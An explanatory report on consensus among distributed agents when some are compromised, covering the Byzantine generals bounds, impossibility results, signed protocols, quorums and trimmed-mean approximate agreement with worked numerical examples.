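# Consensus among agents when some are compromised: random and changing attacks, and language-model agents

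## What is consensus, and what can a compromised agent do to it?

In distributed computing and control theory, consensus is the problem of getting a group of agents to agree on one value or decision by exchanging messages. The agents may be servers that hold copies of a database, sensors that measure the same temperature, drones that must fly in the same direction or, in recent experiments, programs built on language models. If every agent and link worked perfectly, the agents could simply send their values to one another and all apply the same rule to the full list. The problem is harder in practice because machines crash, networks delay messages, and an attacker may take over some of the agents and control what they send.

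An *honest* agent follows the protocol, the shared rules for sending messages and computing a result. A *compromised* agent is faulty or under an attacker's control. Honest agents usually do not know which of their peers are compromised. In this report, n is the number of agents, and f is the largest number of compromised agents that a protocol is designed to tolerate.

### Agreement, validity and termination

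A consensus protocol must meet three conditions. *Agreement* means all honest agents decide the same value. *Validity* ties that value to what the honest agents started with. *Termination* means every honest agent eventually decides.

Without validity, the rule "always decide 0" would count as a solution. Validity has several versions, some stronger than others. A common version requires only that if all honest agents start with the same value, they decide that value. A stronger one requires the decision to be some honest agent's starting value. If three honest agents start at 10, 20 and 30, the common version allows any decision because their values differ, while the stronger one allows only 10, 20 or 30.

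Lamport, Shostak and Pease described the agents as generals around a besieged city, some of them traitors, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). They wanted to prevent a small number of traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but conceded that "bad plan" is hard to define. They therefore considered one sender at a time, a commander giving an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. If every general distributes his opinion under these conditions, all loyal generals end up with the same list of opinions and can take a majority vote on it.

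Agreement and validity are *safety* properties, which require that agents never decide anything wrong. A breach of safety happens at a definite moment, for instance when a second agent announces a decision that contradicts the first. Termination is a *liveness* property, which requires that agents eventually decide something. No finite wait can show that termination has failed, because the decision might still come. A protocol under which nobody ever decides anything is safe but useless. A designer can often keep one property by giving up the other. A bank, for example, would presumably rather have a ledger that stalls for a minute than one that shows two different balances.

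### Timing and the network

Whether agents can achieve termination depends on what they may assume about time. A *synchronous* system has known upper limits on how long a message takes and on how much faster one agent can run than another. The agents can then work in rounds, with every agent sending, receiving and updating in each round. If a message has not arrived by the end of the round, the agent waiting for it can conclude that it will not arrive.

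In an *asynchronous* system, there is no limit on how long a message may take to arrive. Messages may also arrive out of order, and other agents cannot tell an agent that has stopped from one that is slow. In 1985 Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that every deterministic protocol that satisfies agreement and allows both 0 and 1 as outcomes has a possible run in which no agent ever decides. This holds even if the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, and at most one agent stops without warning. The proof finds a starting point from which both outcomes are possible, then shows that some order of deliveries keeps both possible forever.

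The theorem rules out a guarantee of termination, but it does not show that real systems will hang. Fischer and colleagues suggested using more realistic timing assumptions or requiring termination only with probability 1. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, by Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, adopted more realistic timing assumptions. In one version of its model, limits on delay and speed exist, but the agents do not know them in advance. The paper later won a prize, and the award citation, DISC's *The 2007 Edsger W. Dijkstra Prize in Distributed Computing* (2007), credits it with helping to establish that a system can stay safe at all times and make progress whenever the network is stable.

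The other assumption is about which agents can communicate with each other. A *communication graph* has a node for each agent and an edge for each link that carries messages. In a fully connected graph, every agent receives messages from every other. Sparser graphs require less communication and are often unavoidable for radios or robots with limited range, but they give a compromised agent more influence. If a compromised agent is on the only path between two groups, it controls everything either group learns about the other.

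### Exact, approximate and asymptotic agreement

So far the agents have had to pick exactly the same item, such as attack or retreat, or commit or discard. This is *exact agreement* on a discrete value. Many physical tasks need only *approximate agreement*, where the honest agents' final values lie within some tolerance of one another. Lamport and colleagues considered generals who need only attack within ten minutes of each other, and found that this looser requirement does not allow for more traitors in their setting. More than two-thirds of the generals must still be loyal.

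Control engineers usually work with a third form, in which the agents never formally decide. Each one repeatedly replaces its value by a weighted average of its own value and those of its neighbours, and the values draw together over time. The rule is known as the DeGroot update, after the statistician Morris DeGroot:

$$x_i(k+1) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_{ij}\, x_j(k)$$

Here $x_i(k)$ is the value of agent i after k rounds, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that agent i gives to agent j. The weights are never negative, and each agent's weights add up to 1. According to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017), the social psychologist French introduced a special case of this model to study power in groups, and DeGroot generalised it so that experts could merge their probability estimates without any of them having to know everyone's opinion.

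The rule has two attractive properties when all agents are honest. First, an average cannot lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so the largest value in the network never rises and the smallest never falls. Second, the values always settle as long as every agent gives some weight to its own value. Without that weight, two agents that each copy the other would swap values forever. With it, the values settle on one common number, whatever the starting values, exactly when the graph has a *root*, an agent whose influence can reach all the others directly or through intermediaries.

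An agent's position in the network can affect how much its starting value counts, even when no agent misbehaves, so the common number is not always the plain average of the starting values. Proskurnikov and Tempo give the example of three agents in a line, where each averages equally over itself and its direct neighbours. In the final value, the middle agent's starting value has weight 3/7 and each of the others has weight 2/7.

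Averaging does not fit the three conditions above exactly. The values generally get arbitrarily close without becoming equal, so the agents never reach a point of decision and termination does not strictly apply. If a system needs a decision, its designer has to add a stopping rule, which turns the procedure into approximate agreement. Validity usually requires that the final value lie between the smallest and largest of the honest agents' starting values.

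### Crashes, false values and equivocation

The mildest fault is a *crash*, in which an agent works correctly and then stops for good. It may stop while sending its last message, so that only some of its peers receive it, but everything it sent was correct.

An agent that sends *false values, the same to everybody*, is worse. A thermometer stuck at 50 degrees does this. *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks* (Akgün, Aydın and colleagues, 2025) has the same kind of attacker in its equations, where a compromised agent contributes one number per round and all its neighbours receive it. In a simple vote among fully connected agents, such a fault does limited damage, because everyone counts the same ballots and gets the same result, and a few false ballots change that result only if the honest agents were nearly evenly split. Lamport and colleagues thought that in such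 a case neither decision could be called bad.

*Equivocation* means sending different messages to different recipients in the same round, and it breaks that vote. Suppose two honest agents favour attack, two favour retreat, and a fifth, compromised agent sends "attack" to the first pair and "retreat" to the second. The first pair counts three votes to two for attack, and the second counts three to two for retreat. Although all four honest agents have counted correctly, one pair attacks and the other retreats.

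A *Byzantine* agent, named after the generals, can behave in any way. It can crash, send false values, equivocate, coordinate with other compromised agents, or follow the protocol for a thousand rounds before misbehaving. The fault need not be malicious. For example, a failing circuit can output a voltage between the levels for 0 and 1, which one receiver may register as 0 and another as 1. Because the definition places no limit on behaviour, a protocol that withstands f Byzantine agents also withstands f agents with any milder fault, under the same assumptions about timing and the network. However, it needs more honest agents than a protocol designed only for milder faults.

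### Four agents, one of them compromised

Averaging does not protect agents even against the stuck thermometer. Suppose four agents are fully connected and work in synchronous rounds. In each round, every honest agent replaces its value with the equally weighted average of all four values. The three honest agents start at 10, 20 and 30, and the compromised agent sends 50 in every round.

After the first round, each honest agent holds (10 + 20 + 30 + 50)/4 = 27.5, so the three already agree. Each holds (27.5 + 27.5 + 27.5 + 50)/4 = 33.125 after the second round and about 37.3 after the third. Every round removes a quarter of the remaining distance to 50, the attacker's value. The honest agents reach about 48.3 after ten rounds and about 49.9 after twenty, and they keep moving towards 50 while agreeing with each other. If the three had been alone in the network, they would have settled on 20.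 This is the *nominal value*, the value the honest agents would have reached if no agent had been compromised.

The other agents can't tell from the first round that the fourth agent is compromised, because an honest agent with a reading of 50 would have sent the same message. An honest agent would then have moved to 27.5 with the others and stayed there. The compromised agent does harm by refusing to move while the others keep giving weight to its value.

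The result does not depend on these numbers. *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent* (Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson, 2019) studies DeGroot averaging with one agent that never changes its value. If influence can travel from any ordinary agent to any other, and at least one of them gives the stubborn agent some positive weight, however small, then all of them converge to the stubborn agent's value. Collect the weights the ordinary agents give one another in a matrix Q and the weights they give the stubborn agent in a column r. Their values tend to $(I-Q)^{-1} r$ times the stubborn value, and because each agent's weights add up to 1, $(I-Q)^{-1} r$ is a column of ones. The ordinary agents' starting values therefore have no effect on the limit, and adding more honest agents can slow the convergence but not change the value they reach.

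When two stubborn agents hold different values, the others can settle permanently at values between theirs. In an example from Proskurnikov and Tempo, an agent that gives equal weight to itself and to two stubborn neighbours ends halfway between the neighbours' values.

Now suppose the compromised agent equivocates, sending 0 to the first agent, 25 to the second and 50 to the third in every round. After one round the honest agents hold 15, 21.25 and 27.5. The gap between the lowest and highest of these values then stays at 12.5 as they rise towards 18.75, 25 and 31.25. The honest agents therefore never agree, whereas with the constant 50 they still reached agreement but lost validity.

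One remedy is for each agent to discard the most extreme values it receives before averaging, which works if the network meets certain conditions. Another is for each agent to learn over time which neighbours to ignore. How well either works depends on how the attack behaves from one round to the next.

### Three meanings of "dynamic attack"

The phrase "dynamic attack" can refer to three different situations, and a guarantee for one of them does not carry over to the others.

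The set of compromised agents may change, which is called a *mobile fault*. For example, an attacker might control the fourth agent in one round and the second in the next. The fourth agent then follows the protocol again, perhaps with a corrupted value in its memory. Over a long enough run, every agent may be compromised at some point, so permanently blacklisting compromised agents could eventually exclude all of them.

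The compromised agents can also stay the same while the *times at which they attack* change. An *intermittent attacker* sends false values in some rounds and behaves normally in others, and its *attack rate* is the probability that it attacks in a given round. The title of the paper by Akgün and colleagues refers to this kind of attack. In their model, the compromised set is fixed but unknown to the honest agents, and each compromised agent chooses in every round whether to attack, with a probability that may depend on what it did before.

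This kind of restraint only slows the attacker down. If the fourth agent in the example sends 50 once and then follows the averaging rule, all four agents stay at 27.5, because averaging never moves them back towards 20. If it sends 50 in one round out of ten and follows the rule in the other nine, the honest agents still drift to 50, about ten times more slowly. But the same agent sends the false value each time, so evidence against it can accumulate.

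Finally, the *network itself* may change, even without an attacker, as links fail and reappear or as robots move in and out of range. The graph may then lack connections at the times when a convergence proof requires them. Akgün and colleagues keep their graph fixed and cite random link failures as a separate line of work.

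## How many compromised agents can exact agreement survive?

The classical theorems on exact agreement assume that the communication graph and the set of compromised agents stay fixed for the whole run. They let a Byzantine agent do anything in any round, so they cover intermittent attackers, but not faults that move from agent to agent.

Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) proved in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that, without signatures, a fully connected group of n agents (three or more) working in synchronous rounds can guarantee exact agreement despite f compromised agents if and only if n is at least 3f + 1. An honest majority, which requires only 2f + 1 agents, is therefore not enough. In a later note on the paper, Lamport recalled that people had generally assumed three processors could tolerate one faulty one, when in fact four are needed.

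### Three agents, one of them a traitor

In one example, a commander and two lieutenants exchange *oral messages*, Lamport and colleagues' term for messages whose content the sender fully controls. Every message arrives, and the receiver knows who sent it and can tell when an expected message is missing.

Suppose first that the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the commander ordered him to retreat. Lieutenant 1 now has an order to attack and a report of an order to retreat. Since the commander is loyal, validity requires Lieutenant 1 to attack.

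Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and each lieutenant truthfully reports his order to the other. Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages as before, so he must attack again. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey his direct order and retreat, so the two honest lieutenants do opposite things. Further discussion does not help, because the traitor can keep telling each lieutenant the same story. Pease and colleagues proved the result for any number of rounds, even infinitely many.

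Lamport and colleagues warned readers to be suspicious of this kind of informal argument, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. In *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems*, Fischer, Lynch and Merritt (1986) gave a rigorous argument that is almost as short. Their setting has no commander. Three agents, A, B and C, each start with a value of 0 or 1, and if all honest agents start with the same value, they must decide on it.

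Assume that three programs exist that solve this problem with one compromised agent. Take two copies of each program and wire the six copies into a ring, in the order A, B, C, A′, B′, C′ and back to A. Start A, B and C at 0, and A′, B′ and C′ at 1. Every copy has one neighbour of each of the other two kinds, just as it would in a triangle, so it runs normally and cannot detect the ring. Three neighbouring pairs then lead to a contradiction:

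- B and C both start at 0. Everything they receive is what they would receive in a triangle where a compromised A behaves like A towards B and like A′ towards C. By validity, both decide 0.
- A′ and B′ both start at 1. They receive what they would in a triangle with a compromised C, so both decide 1.
- C and A′ receive what they would in a triangle with a compromised B. By agreement, they decide the same value. But C has decided 0 and A′ has decided 1.

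So no such programs can exist. The proof requires only that the compromised agent can behave differently toward its two neighbours and invent the messages it claims to have received.

The result for larger groups follows from the result for three. Suppose six generals had a protocol that could withstand two traitors. Three generals could then run it by each simulating two of the six. A single traitor among the three would control only two simulated generals, so the three could reach agreement despite the traitor, which is impossible. The same construction rules out a protocol for n generals that withstands f traitors whenever n is at most 3f.

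### Four agents, message by message

Adding a third lieutenant breaks the tie. When f = 1, the oral-messages algorithm of Lamport and colleagues takes two rounds. In the first, the commander sends his order to each lieutenant. In the second, each lieutenant tells the other two what order he received. Each lieutenant then has three versions of the order, one from the commander and two from the other lieutenants, and obeys the majority. He treats a missing message as "retreat".

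Suppose the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 3 is a traitor. The commander sends "attack" to all three lieutenants, and each lieutenant then reports the order to the other two. Lieutenants 1 and 2 report "attack", but Lieutenant 3 reports "retreat". Lieutenants 1 and 2 each have two copies of "attack" and one of "retreat", so they follow the majority and attack. They would still attack if Lieutenant 3 told each of them a different lie, because each already has two copies of the true order.

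Now let the commander be the traitor. He orders Lieutenants 1 and 2 to attack and Lieutenant 3 to retreat. The three lieutenants report truthfully:

| Receiver | From the commander | From Lieutenant 1 | From Lieutenant 2 | From Lieutenant 3 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 1 | attack | – | attack | retreat | attack |
| Lieutenant 2 | attack | attack | – | retreat | attack |
| Lieutenant 3 | retreat | attack | attack | – | attack |

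Lieutenant 3 abandons the order he received from the commander because the other two lieutenants report receiving a different one. Whatever the commander sends, all three lieutenants end up with the same three orders, so they reach the same result.

If each of the four agents takes a turn as commander, all honest agents obtain the same list of everyone's values, a condition that Pease and colleagues named *interactive consistency*. This solves the equivocation problem that made plain averaging fail earlier, when three honest agents started at 10, 20 and 30 and the fourth sent them 0, 25 and 50 respectively. If the honest agents first tell one another what the fourth agent sent, each has the reports 0, 25 and 50. No value has a majority, so they use the median, 25, which Lamport and colleagues allow as an alternative. All three then have the list 10, 20, 30, 25 and compute the same average,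 21.25.

If the fourth agent had sent 50 to everybody, the shared list would have been 10, 20, 30, 50 and the average 27.5. The algorithm gives honest agents the same inputs but doesn't detect false ones, so the agents need a final rule that resists outliers. With four agents and one traitor, the second-smallest number on the list is always within the range of the honest agents' numbers.

For larger f the algorithm becomes recursive. A lieutenant who relays an order might send different reports to different people, so each report needs the same protection as the original order. Every lieutenant therefore acts as commander in a smaller copy of the algorithm, designed for one traitor fewer. This takes f + 1 rounds, and the number of messages grows very fast. Distributing a single order takes 9 messages among four agents, 156 among seven and 3,609 among ten. Dolev and Strong (1982), in *Polynomial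 Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, reduced the growth to at most the order of n⁵ messages, but their algorithm takes 4f + 4 rounds.

For n ≥ 3f + 1, the theorem guarantees that *some* protocol works, not that any group with fewer than a third of its members compromised will agree. The four averaging agents and the five voters of the previous section met the bound and still failed, because neither group was running a protocol that could guarantee agreement. Lamport and colleagues also assume that a loyal general executes his algorithm correctly, so a well-meaning agent that miscounts or forgets to relay a report must be included in f.

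### What signatures change

Signatures help agents verify relayed messages. The lieutenants already know who sent each message they receive, but when Lieutenant 2 tells Lieutenant 1 that the commander ordered a retreat, Lieutenant 1 can't tell whether the commander actually did. Anyone can check the signature on a *signed message*, however many agents have relayed it, and nobody can forge an honest agent's signature or alter what that agent signed without detection. Signing the messages can therefore remove the 3f + 1 bound, while a secure connection between each pair of servers leaves it in place.

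With signatures, three generals can reach agreement despite one traitor. To claim that the commander ordered a retreat, Lieutenant 2 has to produce a signed retreat order, and a loyal commander never wrote one. If the commander signs two contradictory orders, the lieutenants exchange them, see both signatures, and fall back on the same default. The ring proof also fails with signatures. In its last step, the compromised B has to pass on messages from a copy of A that started at 0, while the real A started at 1, so B would need A's signature on messages that A never sent.

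A traitor can still withhold a message or send it late, which can defeat a careless protocol. Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing, illustrates this with a two-round protocol for one traitor. The sender signs a value and sends it to every agent, each agent forwards what it received, and each accepts the value if it has seen exactly one. A compromised sender can stay silent in the first round and then send a signed value to only some of the agents in the second. Those agents accept the value, while the others have seen nothing and choose the default. No round is left for the agents to forward the value to the others.

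Dolev and Strong's 1983 protocol closes this gap with chains of signatures. Each agent adds its signature to a value before forwarding it, and a value that arrives in round k counts only if it carries k different signatures, the sender's first. The protocol runs for f + 1 rounds, so a value that arrives in the last round must carry f + 1 signatures. With at most f traitors, at least one of those signatures belongs to an honest agent, who had already sent the value to everyone else. Agents need to forward only the first two values they see, because two different values signed by the sender prove that it is a traitor. The signed algorithm of Lamport and colleagues is very similar, but Decentralized Thoughts points out that it does not explicitly require agents to reject short chains that arrive late.

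This protocol, in which one sender distributes one value, works for any f smaller than n. Lamport's note on the 1980 paper gives 2f + 1 as the requirement with signatures, but that bound applies when every agent has a starting value and the honest agents must decide their common value whenever they have one. In that case, more than half the agents must be honest. Suppose half the agents start at 0, the other half start at 1, and everyone follows the protocol. The first group cannot rule out that the second consists entirely of traitors pretending to have started at 1, in which case validity requires the first group to decide 0. By the same reasoning, the second group must decide 1, so the two groups disagree. Signatures don't help because no one has forged or contradicted anything.

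The signed protocols also require agents to know one another's keys before they start and to communicate in synchronous rounds, because whether a chain of signatures counts depends on when it arrives. An agent that was offline cannot check the arrival time afterwards. A traitor can also replay a genuine signature from an earlier decision, so Lamport and colleagues advised adding sequence numbers to the messages.

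### Why f + 1 rounds are necessary

Both the oral and the signed algorithm take f + 1 rounds, and no deterministic protocol can always finish sooner. Dolev and Strong proved this for every kind of message, signed or not, as long as at least two agents are honest. The lower bound holds even if compromised agents do nothing worse than fail to pass messages on.

The proof starts with a run in which every agent is honest and the sender's value is 1, so every agent decides 1. It then removes messages one at a time. Removing a message from the last round changes only what its recipient sees. Some other honest agent sees exactly what it saw before, so it still decides 1, and by agreement so do the other honest agents. If a message is removed from an earlier round, the recipient could report the loss. The proof therefore first removes every message the recipient sends in later rounds, which requires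 further compromised agents, one for each round.

If the protocol has only f rounds, f compromised agents are enough to carry this procedure back to the beginning. It ends in a run where the sender sends nothing and the honest agents still decide 1. Starting from a sender with value 0, the same procedure leads to the same silent run, but with decision 0, which is a contradiction. One more round would prevent this, because the procedure would then need f + 1 compromised agents.

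The bound applies to the worst case, and protocols that use random choices can do better on average. The signed protocols in *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds, Expected O(n^2) Communication* tolerate f compromised agents out of 2f + 1. They need an expected 10 rounds if the attacker chooses its victims in advance, or 16 if it chooses them during the run. These figures do not grow with f, whereas a deterministic protocol that tolerates 30 compromised agents needs 31 rounds in the worst case.

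### How well connected the network must be

The results so far assume that every agent can reach every other directly. *The Byzantine generals strike again* (Dolev, 1982) covers sparser networks. Without signatures, agreement is possible exactly when f is less than a third of the agents and less than half of the network's *connectivity*, the smallest number of agents whose removal splits the network. The connectivity must therefore be at least 2f + 1, so by Menger's theorem any two agents are joined by at least 2f + 1 paths that share no intermediate agent.

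An honest agent can safely send a value to an agent it has no direct link to by sending one copy along each of these paths. The f compromised agents can alter the copies on at most f paths, so at least f + 1 copies arrive intact and the receiver can take the majority value. Once agents can communicate reliably in this way, they can run an agreement algorithm such as the one for oral messages.

With only 2f paths, there can be as many false copies as true ones. Four agents are enough for f = 1, but if they are connected in a ring, each can reach the one opposite only through its two neighbours. If one neighbour passes on "0" and the other "1", the receiver cannot tell which is lying. Dolev (1981), in *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment*, described the compromised agent in such a network as a filter that can make the two sides see different values forever. Adding the two diagonal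 links solves the problem.

The agents do not need to know the layout of the network. In Dolev's 1981 paper, each relay adds to a message the name of the neighbour it came from. A compromised relay can invent an earlier route, but the next honest agent records that relay's name. The forgeries from f compromised relays therefore cannot look like more than f independent copies.

Signatures lower this requirement too. Agents can reject forged copies of a message, so a single path of honest agents is enough. Lamport and colleagues showed that signed agreement on a commander's order works whenever the honest agents are all connected through one another, though longer paths take more rounds. With signatures, a failed link only removes a connection from the network, whereas agents running the oral algorithm can't distinguish it from a faulty agent, so it counts toward the f faults they can tolerate.

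### When messages have no deadline

All these protocols require agents to know when a round is over. In an asynchronous system, agents cannot know this. Fischer and colleagues proved that no deterministic agreement protocol can guarantee termination in such a system if even one agent might crash.

Both outcomes must be possible from at least one starting point. With three agents, we can change the starting values one at a time, from 0, 0, 0 to 1, 0, 0, then 1, 1, 0 and finally 1, 1, 1. The first must lead to 0 and the last to 1. If every starting point had a fixed outcome, the outcome would have to change between two neighbours in this list, which differ in only one agent's value. But if that agent crashed before sending anything, the others could not tell the two starting points apart and would make the same decision in both.

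The network can then keep the outcome open for ever. If it could not, there would be a critical moment at which the order of two deliveries settled the decision. If the messages go to different agents, the order cannot matter, because the system ends in the same state either way. If they go to the same agent, that agent might crash before telling anyone which came first, and the others would have to decide without knowing. Both cases contradict the assumption that the order settled the decision, so the network can go on delivering every message without a decision ever becoming inevitable. No agent crashes in this endless run, but the agents still cannot wait for one another, because any one of them might have crashed.

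Agreement fails here because of when agents crash, not how many crash. Fischer and colleagues also gave a protocol that always reaches a decision if a majority of the agents are alive at the start and none of them dies later, even though no agent knows at first which others are dead.

Agents can get around the theorem by flipping coins. The crash-failure version of Ben-Or's 1983 protocol requires that fewer than half the agents fail. Each round consists of two exchanges, and in each exchange an agent waits for only n − f messages, since the remaining f agents may have crashed. In the first exchange, the agents send their current values. If an agent receives the same value from more than half of all n agents, it proposes that value in the second exchange. Otherwise, it reports that it has no proposal. An agent that then receives at least f + 1 proposals decides the proposed value. An agent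 that receives 1 to f proposals adopts the proposed value as its current value, and an agent that receives none sets its current value to 0 or 1 at random.

Two different values can't both be proposed in the same round, because each would need the support of more than half the agents. If any agent decides on a value, at least f + 1 agents proposed it. Every other agent misses at most f messages, so it receives at least one of these proposals and adopts the value. In the next round, all agents start with that value and decide on it. As long as no agent has decided, the random choices will eventually match. A run that never ends is still possible, as the theorem requires, but its probability is zero.

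The expected number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Ben-Or's version for Byzantine agents also needed more than 5f agents to tolerate f compromised ones. Bracha's 1984 protocol needed only 3f + 1.

### Partial synchrony and quorums

The other way to get around the theorem is to assume partial synchrony, under which a protocol may use time-outs to make progress but must never rely on them for safety. Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, which Castro and Liskov published in 1999 for replicated servers, takes this approach. One server acts as leader and proposes which request to carry out next. The others vote in two stages, each of which needs matching votes from a *quorum* of 2f + 1 out of 3f + 1 servers. If the leader stalls, the others time out and replace it.

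The size of the quorum keeps this safe. Two quorums contain 4f + 2 members between them, counting shared members twice, but there are only 3f + 1 servers. They must therefore have at least

$$2(2f+1) - (3f+1) = f+1$$

members in common. At most f of these are compromised, so at least one is honest. An honest server never votes for two different requests at the same position in the sequence, which means that two conflicting requests cannot both obtain a quorum, however late the messages arrive. The overlap also protects decisions when the leader changes. The new leader must collect reports from 2f + 1 servers, and at least one honest server among them took part in any earlier quorum and reports what it voted for. Pease and colleagues had already used the same counting argument in 1980 to prove that their algorithm for 3f + 1 processors was correct.

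The calculation also shows why the extra f agents are needed when messages can be late. Any f agents may have crashed, so an agent cannot wait for more than n − f votes. With n = 2f + 1, that leaves quorums of f + 1, and two of these may share only one member, which may be compromised. Suppose there are three agents, A starts at 0, B starts at 1, and the network delays all messages between A and B. The compromised agent C acts towards A like an honest agent that started at 0, and towards B like one that started at 1. B may have crashed, so A eventually decides 0 based on its own vote and C's. B decides 1 in the same way. Signatures would not prevent this, because C signs only its own messages. A and B discover the contradiction only after both have decided.

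An agent that waits for n − f votes may thus miss the votes of f honest but slow agents, and f of the votes it receives may come from compromised agents. In that case, only n − 2f of the votes it receives are honest, and these outnumber the compromised votes only if n is greater than 3f.

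## How can agents average safely by discarding extreme values?

In the earlier example of plain averaging, one agent that kept sending 50 pulled three honest agents to 50. Exact agreement prevents this, but it takes f + 1 rounds and a great many relayed messages. When the honest agents only need to end up close together, they can use a simpler rule in which each agent ignores the highest and lowest numbers it receives and averages the rest.

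In 1986 Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, turned this into a method for approximate agreement in fully connected groups. In each synchronous round, an honest agent does the following:

1. It sends its current value to every agent, including itself.
2. It collects n values and fills in a default for any that is missing.
3. It sorts them and discards the f lowest and the f highest.
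4. It averages the lowest remaining value and every f-th one after it.

When f = 1, the last step averages all the remaining values. The method needs at least 3f + 1 agents, as does exact agreement without signatures.

### The four agents again

Three honest agents start at 10, 20 and 30, and the compromised agent sends 50 to everybody. Each honest agent sorts 10, 20, 30 and 50, drops the 10 and the 50, and moves to 25, the average of the remaining two. In the next round it sorts 25, 25, 25 and 50, drops one 25 and the 50, and stays at 25.

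Now suppose the compromised agent equivocates, sending 0 to the agent at 10 and 50 to the other two. The first agent sorts 0, 10, 20 and 30, keeps the middle two and moves to their average, 15. The others move to 25 as before. The spread between the honest agents shrinks from 20 to 10. If the attacker keeps sending the same values, the first agent moves to 20, then 22.5, and continues to approach 25, while the other two stay there.

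Dolev and colleagues proved that the spread at least halves in every round, whatever the compromised agents send. A spread of 20 is therefore below 0.01 after 11 rounds. More precisely, each round divides the spread by at least

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n-2f-1}{f} \right\rfloor + 1$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 31 agents, this factor is 29 if f = 1 but only 2 if f = 10.

In an asynchronous network, a deterministic protocol can guarantee approximate agreement but not exact agreement. Each agent works with only n − f values, so the lists of two honest agents can differ more than in a synchronous network, and Dolev and colleagues' protocol needs more than 5f agents.

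### Why the values stay in range

Every value that survives the trimming lies within the range of the honest agents' current values. If a survivor were higher than every honest value, it must have come from a compromised agent, and so must the f values discarded from the top of the list, since they were at least as high. That would make f + 1 compromised senders, one more than the limit. The same reasoning rules out a survivor below the lowest honest value. An average of the survivors therefore lies in the honest range too, so the range never widens from one round to the next.

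The argument applies to each round separately and requires no record of past behaviour, so an intermittent attacker can't get around it by behaving well for a while first.

But discarding extreme values guarantees only that the result stays within the honest agents' range. If the compromised agent in the example sends some number x between 10 and 30, the two middle values are 20 and x, and every agent moves to (20 + x)/2. The attacker can therefore put the result anywhere from 15 to 25, although the nominal value is 20. Sending 50 has the same effect as sending 30. In *Low Complexity Resilient Consensus in Networked Multi-Agent Systems with Adversaries* (2012), LeBlanc and Koutsoukos likewise observed that, under their own filter, an attacker outside the honest range has the same effect as one on its edge. In this example, an attacker's value strictly inside the range is never discarded,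 and nothing about it looks suspicious.

How much this matters depends on how far apart the honest agents start. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of sensors measuring the same quantity. If the honest sensors' readings are close together, any value between them is a reasonable estimate. If honest agents start with very different values, staying in range only loosely limits where they will end up.

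### Trimming among neighbours only

Most sensor and robot networks are not fully connected, so an agent can sort only what its neighbours send. LeBlanc and colleagues designed a filter for this situation, called W-MSR, for *weighted mean-subsequence-reduced*. In each round, an honest agent i works as follows:

1. It receives a value from each neighbour and sorts them.
2. It discards the f highest of the values above its own. If there are fewer than f of these, it discards them all. It does the same with the values below its own.
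3. It moves to a weighted average of its own value and those that remain.

If $R_i(k)$ is the set of neighbours whose values survive in round k, the update is

$$x_i(k+1) = w_{ii}(k)\,x_i(k) + \sum_{j \in R_i(k)} w_{ij}(k)\, x_j(k)$$

The weights add up to 1, and each is at least some fixed positive number. The rule is the DeGroot update with a changing list of neighbours. If neighbour j equivocates, $x_j(k)$ means the value it sent to agent i. The agent has to know f, but it doesn't need to know how the network is connected or which agents are compromised.

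Similar filters differ in whether an agent can discard its own value. In the 1986 rule it can, because the agent sorts its own value with the others. LeBlanc and Koutsoukos's filter does the same, but an agent with fewer than 2f neighbours does not change its value. The filter in *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs*, by Vaidya, Tseng and Liang (2012), discards the f lowest and f highest values received and always keeps the agent's own.

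In the example with a constant 50, the agent at 10 has no lower value to discard under W-MSR, so it drops only the 50 and averages 10, 20 and 30. The honest agents therefore move to 20, 25 and 25 instead of all reaching 25 in one round. The agent at 20 then approaches the other two over the following rounds. The range argument still works, since an honest agent's own value is honest by definition.

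### A well-connected network where trimming fails

Connectivity settled which sparse networks allow exact agreement, but it does not settle where trimming works. Consider these six agents, all honest:

```
1 --------------- 4
| \             / |
|   2 ------- 5   |
| /             \ |
3 --------------- 6
```

Agents 1, 2 and 3 start at 0, and agents 4, 5 and 6 start at 100. Each agent has two neighbours in its own group and one in the other. With f = 1, agent 1 receives 0, 0 and 100. It discards the 100 as a possible attack and stays at 0. Agent 4 discards the 0 and stays at 100. Every agent does the same in every round, so the values never change.

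The network has connectivity 3, which meets Dolev's requirement of 2f + 1 for exact agreement when f = 1. Adding more agents to each side doesn't help. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) describes the general version, in which each half is fully connected and every agent is linked to exactly one agent in the other half. With 1,000 agents, this network has connectivity 500, but trimming with f = 1 still fails to bring them to agreement.

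Hypercubes have the same weakness, as Vaidya and colleagues pointed out. A ten-dimensional hypercube has 1,024 agents and connectivity 10. But if it is split in half along any dimension, each agent has only one link to the other half, so no filter of this kind can guarantee agreement, even for f = 1.

### Robust graphs

The two sides are stuck because no agent receives enough values from outside its own group. LeBlanc and colleagues introduced a property for W-MSR, *robustness*, that rules this out. A group of agents is *r-reachable* if at least one member has r or more neighbours outside the group. A graph is *r-robust* if, in every pair of non-empty groups with no member in common, at least one is r-reachable. The six-agent network is 1-robust but not 2-robust, because each agent has only one neighbour on the other side.

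A network must be at least (f + 1)-robust for W-MSR to work. Otherwise it contains two groups in which every agent has at most f neighbours outside its own group, and each agent may discard the values from all of those neighbours.

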